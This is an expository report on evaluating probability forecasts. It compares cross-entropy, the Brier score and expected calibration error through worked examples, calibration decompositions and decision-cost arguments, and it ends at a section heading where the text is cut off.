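# Cross-entropy and expected calibration error: how each scores probability forecasts, and what each shows when the world changes

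## Probability forecasts and the two ways of scoring them

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event that will either happen or not, such as rain tomorrow, a borrower's default or a patient's return to hospital within a month. Meteorologists were writing about percentage forecasts of rain by 1920, and most machine-learning classifiers now give probabilities. A single outcome rarely shows that a forecast was wrong, since a forecast of 0.3 allows for rain. To judge a forecaster, whether a person or a model, we need to collect many forecasts with their outcomes and summarize them in a score.

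Cross-entropy and expected calibration error (ECE) are two widely used scores for probability forecasts in machine learning. Cross-entropy penalizes each forecast according to the probability it gave to what actually happened, then averages the penalties. ECE compares forecasts with observed frequencies. If a model gave a probability of 0.7 to each of a thousand events, about 700 of them should have happened. A model can improve on one score while getting worse on the other, which makes it harder to judge whether a model built on old data still works after the world has changed.

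### Cross-entropy and the Brier score

Take $n$ events. Write $f_i$ for the forecast of event $i$, and let the outcome $y_i$ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The cross-entropy is

$$\text{CE} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i \ln f_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-f_i)\,\big].$$

For any event, one of the two terms in the bracket is zero. The other gives a score of $-\ln f_i$ if the event happened and $-\ln(1-f_i)$ if it did not. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.105 when the event happens and 2.303 when it does not, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.693 either way. Lower is better, and the total is zero only if every forecast is both certain and correct.

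Cross-entropy is also called log loss, negative log-likelihood (NLL) and, among meteorologists, the ignorance score. Some papers report the sum over all events instead of the average, so absolute values from different papers may not be directly comparable. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952, and *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) traces today's cross-entropy back to it. Most classifiers minimise cross-entropy during training.

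A forecast of 0 for an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, and one such mistake makes the whole average infinite. Some statisticians consider this a defect. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, answers that an infinite penalty is sometimes accurate, because a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome has nothing left to bet. The betting comparison also gives the units a meaning. If a gambler bets the optimal fraction of his bank each time, the difference between his log score and the bookmaker's equals the logarithm of the factor by which his bank has grown.

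The usual alternative is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-y_i)^2.$$

The Brier score lies between 0 and 1, so no single bad forecast can dominate the average. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), which includes a worked example of ten rain forecasts. His version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2 and was exactly twice the modern binary score. The ten forecasts scored 0.19, or 0.095 on today's scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster with no skill who said 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42, or 0.21 on today's scale.

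### Proper scores

Brier's main worry was that a scoring system might encourage "hedging" or "playing the system", where forecasters report something other than what they believe. A *proper* score removes this incentive because its expected value, meaning its average over many events of the same kind, is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. It is *strictly proper* when no other report does equally well. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definition. Ferrer and Ramos credit the term to Winkler and Murphy, who wrote about weather forecasts in 1968.

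For cross-entropy the proof takes a few lines. Let the event have true probability $p$ and let the forecaster report $q$. With probability $p$ the charge is $-\ln q$, and with probability $1-p$ it is $-\ln(1-q)$, so the expected charge is

$$L(q) = -p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q).$$

Its derivative with respect to $q$ is

$$L'(q) = -\frac{p}{q}+\frac{1-p}{1-q} = \frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}.$$

The denominator is positive for every $q$ strictly between 0 and 1, so the slope is negative when $q$ is below $p$ and positive when $q$ is above it. $L$ therefore has its only minimum at $q=p$. If $p$ is exactly 0 or 1, one of the two terms in $L$ vanishes and the best report is again $p$, so cross-entropy is strictly proper.

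The cost of a wrong report is the difference

$$L(q)-L(p) = p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which information theorists call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. What is left at $q=p$ is the entropy of the event, and no forecaster who knows only $p$ can get below it. With $p=0.7$, an honest report has an expected charge of 0.611. Reporting 0.5 raises it to 0.693, and reporting 0.9 raises it to 0.765, so here exaggeration costs more than an equal amount of timidity.

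The Brier score is also proper. Its expected value is $p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$, which rearranges to $(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$ and is smallest at $q=p$. Some scores that look just as reasonable are not proper. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a teaching note, lists one of them, the absolute loss $|y-q|$, next to the other two. Its expected value is $p+q(1-2p)$, which is linear in $q$. When $p=0.7$, this value falls as $q$ rises, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 minimises the expected loss by forecasting 1.

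The two proper scores penalize small errors differently. If the reported probability differs from the true probability $p$ by a small amount $\delta$, the expected Brier score rises by $\delta^2$ whatever the value of $p$. The expected cross-entropy rises by roughly $\delta^2/(2p(1-p))$, which is $2\delta^2$ at $p=0.5$ and about $50\delta^2$ at $p=0.01$. Cross-entropy therefore penalizes the same error about 25 times as heavily at $p=0.01$ as at $p=0.5$, which matters when forecasting rare events such as bank failures.

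### Calibration in a population and in a sample

A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for every probability $p$ they use, a fraction $p$ of the events given that forecast happen. Someone who gives every event the base rate, the overall fraction of events that happen, is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which events are more likely than others. As Brier wrote in 1950, a good match between forecast and observed probabilities is not enough to show how useful the forecasts are.

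To measure how far a forecaster falls short, imagine an unlimited supply of events from the same source. Write $Y$ for the outcome and $P(Y=1\mid f)$ for the real frequency of the event among all cases with forecast $f$. The *true calibration error* is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|P(Y=1\mid f)-f\big|,$$

the average absolute gap between a forecast and the frequency behind it, with $\mathbb{E}$ standing for the average over the population. If a model says 0.8 for half of all events and 0.4 for the other half, and the real frequencies are 0.7 and 0.4, its true calibration error is 0.05.

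Nobody observes $P(Y=1\mid f)$. If a model's forecasts can take any value between 0 and 1, two of them will rarely coincide, and the "frequency" at 0.7312 then rests on one event and is either 0 or 1. The usual way round this is to pool neighbouring forecasts. Sort them into $M$ bins, for instance ten intervals of width 0.1. In bin $m$, with $n_m$ events, let $\bar f_m$ be the mean forecast and $\bar y_m$ the fraction of events that happened. Then

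$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\bar y_m-\bar f_m\big|.$$

Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014), in *Binary Classifier Calibration*, give this formula with ten bins, along with the maximum calibration error, which takes the largest gap instead of the average. Later papers usually cite their 2015 conference paper, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, for both. Writers use *expected calibration error* for both this binned estimate and the population quantity it estimates, though the name suits an estimate poorly. The University of Washington course note *Comparing Calibration Error Metrics* uses it for the population quantity, written as a sum over the separate values that a forecaster uses. That works for someone who forecasts only in tenths, but if a model's output is continuous, each single value has probability zero and the sum is empty. This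 report follows Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), who in *V-ECE* call the population quantity "calibration error" and its binned estimate "ECE". The true calibration error depends only on the forecaster and the population, while ECE also depends on the sample and the choice of bins. For example, *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) reports image classifiers whose measured error rose when the number of bins did.

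A *reliability diagram* plots the observed frequency in each bin against the bin's mean forecast. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on or near the diagonal. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* calls this procedure "binning and counting" and describes the choice of the number of bins as typically arbitrary. ECE is the average vertical distance of the points from the diagonal, with each point weighted by its share of the events. The points don't show those weights, so a reader can't work out ECE from them alone. Brier's paper already gave similar information in a table of 85 rain forecasts. It rained no more than half the time in any band of forecasts, even the one from 0.80 to 1.00, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust his scale.

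Brier's advice is now called *recalibration*, which means replacing each forecast with a corrected value learned from past outcomes, without changing the underlying model. Recalibration also links calibration to proper scores, because the expected value of any proper score splits into a calibration part, the loss that ideal recalibration would remove, and a refinement part, the loss that would remain. Allan Murphy published the classic three-term version for the Brier score in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973).

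Recalibration cannot make a model better at telling cases apart. This ability is called *discrimination* and is usually measured by the AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting one half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and random guessing would give 0.5. Only the order of the forecasts matters, so halving every forecast leaves the AUC unchanged, even if it changes calibration.

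### Ten forecasts scored by hand

A small data set shows all of these measures at work. A model forecasts ten events, and five of them happen.

| Forecast | Outcome | Log charge | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.223 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.204 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.511 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.511 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1.204 | 0.49 |
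| 0.8 | 1 | 0.223 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.01 |

The log losses add up to 4.297, so the cross-entropy is about 0.430. The squared errors add up to 1.42, so the Brier score is 0.142. Two forecasts, the 0.3 for an event that happened and the 0.7 for one that did not, account for more than half of each total.

Both scores need a baseline to mean much. Ferrer and Ramos suggest dividing each by the score of a forecaster who always gives the base rate. Here that forecaster says 0.5 ten times, for a cross-entropy of 0.693 and a Brier score of 0.25, so the model's ratios are 0.62 and 0.57. A ratio above 1 would mean that the model did worse than always forecasting the base rate. In MacKay's betting terms, a gambler who used the model's ten forecasts to bet at even odds on one event after another, staking the optimal fraction of his bank each time, would have ended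 with nearly fourteen times his starting money.

The AUC is the share of pairs in which an event that happened had a higher forecast than one that did not. Five events happened and five did not, so there are 25 pairs. Of the events that happened, the one with forecast 0.3 outranks three of those that did not, the one with forecast 0.6 outranks four, and the other three outrank all five. That makes 22 of 25 pairs, an AUC of 0.88.

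To calculate ECE, we first group the forecasts into bins, here two of equal width split at 0.5. In the lower bin, the mean forecast is 0.22 and one event in five happened, a gap of 0.02. In the upper bin, the mean forecast is 0.78 and four events in five happened, the same gap. ECE is therefore 0.02, and the model looks almost perfectly calibrated.

Five bins of width 0.2 give a different impression. A forecast on a boundary goes to the upper bin.

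| Bin | Forecasts | Mean forecast | Observed frequency | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

ECE is now 0.18, nine times as large, for the same forecasts and outcomes. The opposite boundary rule happens to give 0.18 as well. The maximum calibration error is 0.40, and it comes from a bin with only one event. With ten bins, the number Naeini and his co-authors used, ECE is 0.30. Another common choice is bins with equal numbers of events. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* prefers these because equal-width bins can leave the high-forecast end empty when one outcome is rare. Five such bins, with two events each, give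 an ECE of 0.14.

The four values differ because gaps in opposite directions cancel inside a wide bin, while chance alone can produce a gap in a narrow one. None of the four is the model's true calibration error, because ten events are too few to measure it with any choice of bins. Cross-entropy and the Brier score are also rough estimates when computed from ten events, but they do not depend on how the forecasts are binned.

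### From many classes to one yes-or-no question

Much of the published evidence on calibration comes from models that choose among many classes, such as image classifiers with a hundred or a thousand labels. For each image, the model gives every label a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. Cross-entropy extends directly to this case as minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. ECE is harder to extend because each forecast is no longer a single number that can be sorted into a bin.

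*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), the paper that did most to spread ECE in deep learning, reduced forecasts over several labels to binary forecasts in a way that has since become standard. The label with the highest probability is the model's guess, and its probability is the *confidence*, which is treated as a forecast that the guess is right. If a model gives 0.6 to "cat", 0.3 to "dog" and 0.1 to "fox", its forecast that "cat" is correct is 0.6. Among a hundred guesses with confidence 0.8, eighty should be right. ECE then follows from the binary formula, with the fraction of correct guesses in each bin as the observed frequency.

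Top-guess ECE ignores the probabilities a model gives to every label except its top guess. Ferrer and Ramos object that those other probabilities may be badly off without affecting the score. They also object that some researchers, including Guo and colleagues, use the top-guess version even for problems with only two classes, where it is unnecessary.

Checking only the top guess can hide calibration errors, even with two classes. Suppose a model forecasts a disease with probability 0.8 for half of its patients and 0.2 for the other half, and the disease turns out to be present in 90 per cent of the first half and 30 per cent of the second. Every forecast is 0.1 too low, so the true calibration error for the disease is 0.1. The model's top guess is "disease" for the first half and "no disease" for the second, each with confidence 0.8. These guesses are right for 90 per cent of the first half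 and 70 per cent of the second, or 80 per cent of all patients. The top guess is therefore perfectly calibrated, even though the model understates the risk in both halves. With two classes, however, if the forecasts of the disease are calibrated, the confidences in the top guess are too.

Both versions appear in medical work under the same name. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* computes ECE on the probability of one fixed event, the presence of a carcinoma. *Integrating Confidence, Difficulty, and Language Model Calibration for Better Explainability* defines calibration in terms of the top guess, in work on coding clinical documents. The fixed-event version is the relevant one for a doctor who wants to know a patient's risk, while the top-guess version suits someone deciding when to trust a classifier's answer and when to pass the case to a human.

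Researchers wanted a separate measure of calibration because of a problem that *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) describes. They train their models on a proper score and often still get uncalibrated probabilities, and the score does not directly show how much of the loss is due to miscalibration. Ferrer and Ramos accept calibration measures only for diagnosing this problem. In their view, a developer can use one to decide whether to add a recalibration step, but should use only a proper score to decide which of two models has the better probabilities.

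### Three kinds of shift

Calibration depends on both the forecaster and the population. The same unchanged model can be calibrated in one hospital but not in another, or calibrated this year but not five years later. A difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is later applied to is a *shift*, and statisticians distinguish three kinds by what changes.

In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the chance of the event for any given input stays the same. For example, a hospital may begin to admit older patients, while patients of any given age and condition fare as before. In *label shift*, the base rate changes but the mix of inputs within each outcome stays the same, as when an epidemic makes a disease more common without changing its symptoms. In *concept shift*, the chance of the event changes for the same input, as when a new treatment lowers the risk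 of death for patients with the same records.

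## Four forecasters of the same events, ranked in opposite orders

Cross-entropy and calibration error can rank forecasters differently even when the world hasn't changed. Suppose half of all events are likely, with a true probability of 0.9, and the other half are unlikely, with a true probability of 0.1. Forecaster A always says 0.5, the base rate. B says 0.9 for likely events and 0.1 for unlikely ones, C says 0.99 and 0.01, and D says 0.999 and 0.001. B, C and D all know which events are likely and differ only in how confident their forecasts are. We assume an unlimited number of events, so chance doesn't affect the results.

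### Scoring the four

The unlikely events mirror the likely ones, so the average loss on likely events is also the average over all events. A likely event happens nine times in ten, and a forecaster who gives it probability $q$ has a cross-entropy of $-0.9\ln q-0.1\ln(1-q)$. For the four forecasters this comes to

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & 0.9(0.693)+0.1(0.693)=0.693\\
\text{B:}\quad & 0.9(0.105)+0.1(2.303)=0.325\\
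\text{C:}\quad & 0.9(0.010)+0.1(4.605)=0.470\\
\text{D:}\quad & 0.9(0.001)+0.1(6.908)=0.692
\end{aligned}$$

Calculating the true calibration error takes only subtraction. Half of the events to which A gives 0.5 happen, so A's error is 0. B's error is also 0. C forecasts 0.99 where the real frequency is 0.9 and 0.01 where it is 0.1, so its error is 0.09 in both cases. D's error is 0.099.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Cross-entropy | True calibration error | AUC |
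|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.470 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.999, 0.001 | 0.692 | 0.099 | 0.9 |

A always gives the base rate, so A is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell likely events from unlikely ones. C's cross-entropy is about a third lower than A's, but C's calibration error is much higher. Someone who chose between them by calibration error would pick A and lose the information in C's forecasts.

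C and D have almost the same calibration error, but D's cross-entropy is nearly 50 per cent higher. One event in ten goes against the forecast, and each of these events adds 4.6 to C's total loss and 6.9 to D's. They account for 99.9 per cent of D's total loss. MacKay's betting comparison illustrates the difference. Each forecaster bets on ten events at even odds, staking the fraction of the bank that looks optimal given their own forecast, and wins nine of the ten bets. A never bets. B stakes 80 per cent each time and finishes with about 40 times the starting bank. C stakes 98 per cent and finishes with 9 times. D stakes 99.8 per cent and finishes with almost exactly the starting bank, even though it reaches about 500 times that amount before the loss if the losing bet comes last.

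### Splitting the loss in two

A and D have nearly the same cross-entropy, but for different reasons. To separate these reasons, let $r=P(Y=1\mid f)$ be the real frequency of the event among all cases with forecast $f$. For D, $r$ is 0.9 when $f$ is 0.999. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, shows how to split any strictly proper score for any finite number of outcomes. For cross-entropy and yes-or-no events, the derivation takes three steps.

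Start by sorting the events into groups with the same forecast. In the group with forecast $f$, a fraction $r$ of the events happen, so the average loss is

$$-r\ln f-(1-r)\ln(1-f).$$

If the forecast had been $r$, the group's loss would have been the entropy $H(r)=-r\ln r-(1-r)\ln(1-r)$. Forecasting $f$ when the true probability is $r$ adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,f)$ to that loss.

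Finally, average over the groups, weighting each by its share of the events:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,f)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[H(r)\big].$$

The first term is the calibration part. It is zero only if every forecast equals the frequency behind it. The second is the refinement part, which depends on how the forecasts sort events into groups and not on the numbers attached to the groups. Four decimals make the sums come out:

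| Forecaster | Calibration part | Refinement part | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6931 | 0.6931 |
| B | 0 | 0.3251 | 0.3251 |
| C | 0.1445 | 0.3251 | 0.4696 |
| D | 0.3666 | 0.3251 | 0.6917 |

B, C and D sort the events into the same groups, so their losses have the same refinement part. Recalibration would turn C and D into B and remove their excess loss, by replacing 0.99 or 0.999 with 0.9 and making the matching change to the low forecasts. It cannot help A, who puts all events into a single group. If the true probabilities moved to 0.99 and 0.01, C would become calibrated and B underconfident, though neither had changed a forecast.

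The refinement part can be divided in two ways. Bröcker writes it as the entropy of the base rate minus a *resolution* term, which measures how far the frequencies in the groups spread around the base rate. That entropy is 0.6931 here, and resolution is 0.3681 for B, C and D and zero for A. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) describes it as the loss of the best possible forecaster, here B, plus a *grouping loss*, which comes from giving one forecast to events with different true probabilities. A gives likely and unlikely events the same forecast, so its refinement part is B's 0.3251 plus a grouping loss of 0.3681.

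According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), the calibration part was once called "validity" and then "reliability", while writers have called the other part sharpness, resolution and refinement. The survey credits DeGroot and Fienberg with showing in 1983 that proper scores in general split into two such parts. Bröcker, writing for meteorologists, remarks that few of them seemed to know the result and that he came across it late himself.

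### The Brier score and Murphy's three terms

The same steps work for the Brier score. In a group with forecast $f$ and frequency $r$, the average squared error is $(f-r)^2+r(1-r)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-Y)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(f-r)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[r(1-r)\big].$$

Murphy's three terms are reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. With $\bar r$ for the base rate,

$$\text{REL}=\mathbb{E}\big[(r-f)^2\big],\qquad \text{RES}=\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\bar r)^2\big],\qquad \text{UNC}=\bar r(1-\bar r).$$

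Reliability (REL) is the calibration part of the score and, despite the name, a high value means the forecaster is unreliable. The refinement part is uncertainty minus resolution (RES). Uncertainty depends only on the events, so a forecaster can improve the score only by lowering REL or raising RES.

| Forecaster | REL | RES | UNC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.2500 |
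| B | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.0900 |
| C | 0.0081 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.0981 |
| D | 0.0098 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.0998 |

Murphy's own derivation is long. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gets the same terms by comparing the scores of three sets of forecasts: those actually issued, the same forecasts after recalibration, and the base rate repeated every time. Reliability is the issued score minus the recalibrated score, resolution is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated score, and uncertainty is the base-rate score. If C's forecasts are the issued set, B's are the recalibrated set and A's are the base-rate set. C's reliability term is then $0.0981-0.09=0.0081$, and its resolution term is $0.25-0.09=0.16$. The same subtractions with cross-entropies give C a calibration term of 0.1445 and a resolution term of 0.3681.

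Siegert's terms are differences between scores, so they always add up exactly to the score of the original forecasts. With Murphy's formula, analysts usually put continuous forecasts into bins and use each bin's mean forecast. The three terms then add up to the Brier score of the bin means, which generally differs from that of the original forecasts.

The Brier score puts D far ahead of A, while cross-entropy separates them by only 0.0015. A fifth forecaster who said 0.9999 and 0.0001 would have a Brier score of 0.1000, far better than A's, but a cross-entropy of 0.921, clearly worse than A's. So two proper scores can also rank forecasters in opposite orders. Bröcker's analysis allows for this. D's forecasts contain at least as much information as A's, because anyone who has them can ignore them and say 0.5. But when forecasters are not calibrated, more information does not guarantee a better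 score, because poor reliability may outweigh good resolution.

The absolute gap that ECE averages cannot be the calibration part of any proper score. Suppose three equally large groups of events have frequencies 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, and we give all of them the same forecast. The calibration part of any strictly proper score is smallest when that forecast is their mean, 0.3, but the average absolute gap is smallest at their median, 0.1, where it is 0.2 instead of 0.27. Ferrer and Ramos use a counterexample of this type to show that no proper score yields the absolute distance, and Berta and colleagues prove that no fixed proper loss can produce the calibration error based on it. We therefore can't get a proper score by adding a refinement term to the true calibration error, which is why papers that report ECE usually report accuracy or AUC beside it.

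### A bound in one direction

The two measures of miscalibration still have a definite relationship. Fix $r$ and consider how $\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,f)-2(f-r)^2$ changes with $f$. Its derivative is

$$(f-r)\left[\frac{1}{f(1-f)}-4\right].$$

Since $f(1-f)$ is never more than one quarter, the bracket is never negative. The expression therefore falls until $f$ reaches $r$ and rises afterwards, and at $f=r$ it equals zero. It follows that $\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,f)\ge 2(f-r)^2$, which is Pinsker's inequality for yes-or-no events. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so

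$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,f)\big]\;\ge\;2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f-r)^2\big]\;\ge\;2\,\big(\mathbb{E}|f-r|\big)^2.$$

The calibration part of cross-entropy is at least twice the square of the true calibration error, so a model with a calibration part of 0.02 cannot have a true calibration error above 0.1. The bound is nearly exact for small errors near 0.5. A forecast of 0.6 for events that happen half the time has a divergence of 0.0204, against a bound of 0.02. The bound is much looser near 0 and 1. For C, the bound is 0.016 and the actual calibration part is 0.144. For D, they are 0.020 and 0.367.

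No bound runs the other way. A forecaster who says 0 for events that happen once in a thousand times has a calibration error of 0.001 on those events and an infinite cross-entropy. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence*, make the general point that two distributions can be as close as we like in absolute terms while their divergence is as large as we like. They do derive an upper bound for the case where the forecasts stay away from 0 and 1. If $m$ is the smaller of $f$ and $1-f$, then

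$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,f)\le\ln\!\left(1+\frac{2(f-r)^2}{m}\right).$$

This gives at most 0.96 for C and 3.03 for D. Both bounds are several times too high, but they show that the difference between the two forecasters comes from $m$, which is ten times smaller for D.

Ferrer and Ramos found a real case of a moderate ECE with a very bad cross-entropy. A speaker-verification system had to decide whether two Australian voice recordings came from the same person. Its binary ECE was 8.6 per cent, but its cross-entropy was 1.97 times that of a forecaster who always gave the base rate. After recalibration the ratio fell to 0.008, so nearly all of the loss had come from miscalibration. The rarer answer was correct for only about 2 per cent of the pairs, which gives the base-rate forecaster a low cross-entropy and so magnifies the ratio. But it also means that an absolute gap of a few percentage points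 can be larger than the base rate.

### Scores as the cost of decisions

Ferrer and Ramos argue that calibration measures should have no part in judging forecasts, and they base this on how people use forecasts. Someone who takes a forecast at face value will choose the action with the lowest expected loss under it. The resulting loss is a proper score for the forecast, because an action chosen using the true probability cannot have a higher expected loss than one chosen using any other number.

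Take a person who must either act on an event or ignore it. A correct choice costs nothing. Ignoring an event that happens costs $1/a$, and acting on one that doesn't happen costs $1/(1-a)$, where $a$ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes the person's situation. The best policy is to act whenever the forecast exceeds $a$. Now add up the costs over all possible thresholds. If the event happens, everyone with a threshold above $f$ has ignored it, and if it doesn't, everyone with a threshold below $f$ has acted on it. The totals are

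$$\int_f^1\frac{da}{a}=-\ln f\qquad\text{and}\qquad\int_0^f\frac{da}{1-a}=-\ln(1-f),$$

which are the two charges in cross-entropy. So cross-entropy is the cost of using the forecasts, averaged over users whose thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. If we first weight each threshold by $2a(1-a)$, the integrals become $(1-f)^2$ and $f^2$, and the result is the Brier score. The weight shrinks towards 0 and 1, which is why the Brier score is more lenient than cross-entropy about errors there.

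Three thresholds show where the four forecasters' losses come from. The entries are average costs per event.

| Threshold | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10.05 |

At any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9, C and D lead to the same actions as B, so their exaggeration does no harm, while A's ignorance leads to large losses. A user with a threshold of 0.95, for whom a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss, is better off with A than with C. This user would follow C's advice by acting on every likely event, and would lose 20 each time one didn't happen. At 0.995 only D's users act, and they lose 200 for each false alarm.

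On this view calibration is neither sufficient for a forecast to be useful, as A shows, nor necessary, as C shows, at least for the many users with thresholds in the middle. Ferrer and Ramos apply this even to high-stakes uses, where other researchers often call calibration essential. They give an example from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. A network called RepVGG-A2 had a top-guess ECE of 3.2 per cent without recalibration, while a smaller network, ResNet-20, had 0.8 per cent after recalibration. Yet RepVGG-A2 had the lower cross-entropy, 0.092 of the base-rate forecaster's against 0.101, and lower costs on all three decision problems that Ferrer and Ramos tried. It was better at telling the pictures apart, and this outweighed its miscalibration.

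They also object to reporting ECE next to accuracy. If one model has the better ECE and the other the better accuracy, the two numbers do not settle which model to use, whereas a proper score does. Even for diagnosis, they prefer their own "calibration loss" to ECE. Calibration loss is the drop in a proper score when a developer adds a recalibration step.

*CalArena* (2026), a large benchmark of recalibration methods, similarly ranks the methods by proper scores and reports ECE only as a diagnostic, because a method can lower ECE while making the forecasts worse overall. In an extreme case, a recalibration that replaced all of C's forecasts with 0.5 would cut the calibration error from 0.09 to 0 but raise the cross-entropy from 0.470 to 0.693.

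### Taking a stated probability at face value

One argument for still reporting calibration is that it helps the same users. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) lists two guarantees that a calibrated forecast gives anyone who acts on it, whatever their loss function. One is "no regrets", meaning that no other rule for acting on the same forecasts would have done better on average. The other is "no surprises", meaning that the loss users expect from the forecasts is the loss they get. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) stresses the second, since people want to know their losses in advance so that they can prepare.

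C's users lack this second guarantee even when they make the best possible decisions. At a threshold of 0.5, each mistake costs 2. C's forecasts imply one mistake in a hundred events, for an average cost of 0.02, but the actual average is 0.20. D's users expect an average of 0.002 and also incur 0.20. An insurer who set premiums by D's forecasts would choose the right customers but still go bankrupt. A's users correctly expect an average cost of 1.00, which is bad, but they can plan for it. Ferrer and Ramos count only the average cost of decisions, which leaves out the harm of planning with the wrong number unless the planning is treated as another decision with its own costs.

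*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) states that a forecaster is calibrated if and only if no user, in any decision problem, has *swap regret*, the amount by which a user could have reduced their loss by consistently treating each forecast value as some other value, for instance reading every 0.99 as 0.9. When the user's loss is the log loss, swap regret is the calibration part of cross-entropy. *Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration* (Luo, Senapati and Sharan, 2025) shows this for forecasts made one after another.

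For other users, the absolute calibration error may be more relevant. Suppose a decision's payoff always lies between 0 and 1. Misjudging a frequency by 0.09 changes any action's expected payoff by at most 0.09, so a user can mistake a worse action for a better one only if their true expected payoffs differ by at most 0.18. A user who trusts a forecaster therefore loses, on average, no more than twice the true calibration error. Hu and Wu's *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) introduced a measure of this loss, the *calibration decision loss*. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) defines it as the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 can lose by trusting the forecasts. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that ECE also limits this loss, but only loosely.

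If a user has two possible actions and loses at most 1 from either kind of mistake, C and D are about equally dangerous. At the worst threshold, the user loses 0.045 more per event by trusting C than by trusting B, and 0.050 more by trusting D than by trusting B. Cross-entropy makes D's miscalibration two and a half times as bad as C's because the losses behind it grow without limit as the threshold approaches 0 or 1. Luo and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that guarantees that hold for all bounded proper losses do not extend to the log loss.

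Ferrer and Ramos accept part of this. They say that developers who know the costs of a particular decision should use those costs as the score, and they recommend cross-entropy only as a default. They prefer it to the Brier score for high-stakes work because it penalises bad forecasts near 0 and 1 more heavily. In one of their simulations, an overconfident model and a calibrated model working on harder data had equal cross-entropies, but the overconfident one had the better Brier score. Whether that counts against the Brier score depends on how many of the model's users have thresholds near 0 or 1, which can't be determined from the forecasts and outcomes alone.

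A single score also doesn't show which fault a forecaster has. From the cross-entropies alone, 0.693 and 0.692, nobody could tell that D needs new labels for the same two groups of events, while A needs new information about the events themselves. Ferrer and Ramos keep calibration measures for this diagnosis, but they say that reporting a system's calibration has no practical role if nobody can change the system. That seems too strong, because a user who cannot change a model can still change how they read it. If D's clients with a threshold of 0.995 learned that "0.999" means 0.9, they would stop acting on it, and their average cost would drop from 10.05 to 0.50.

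## A neural network whose cross-entropy worsens while its accuracy improves

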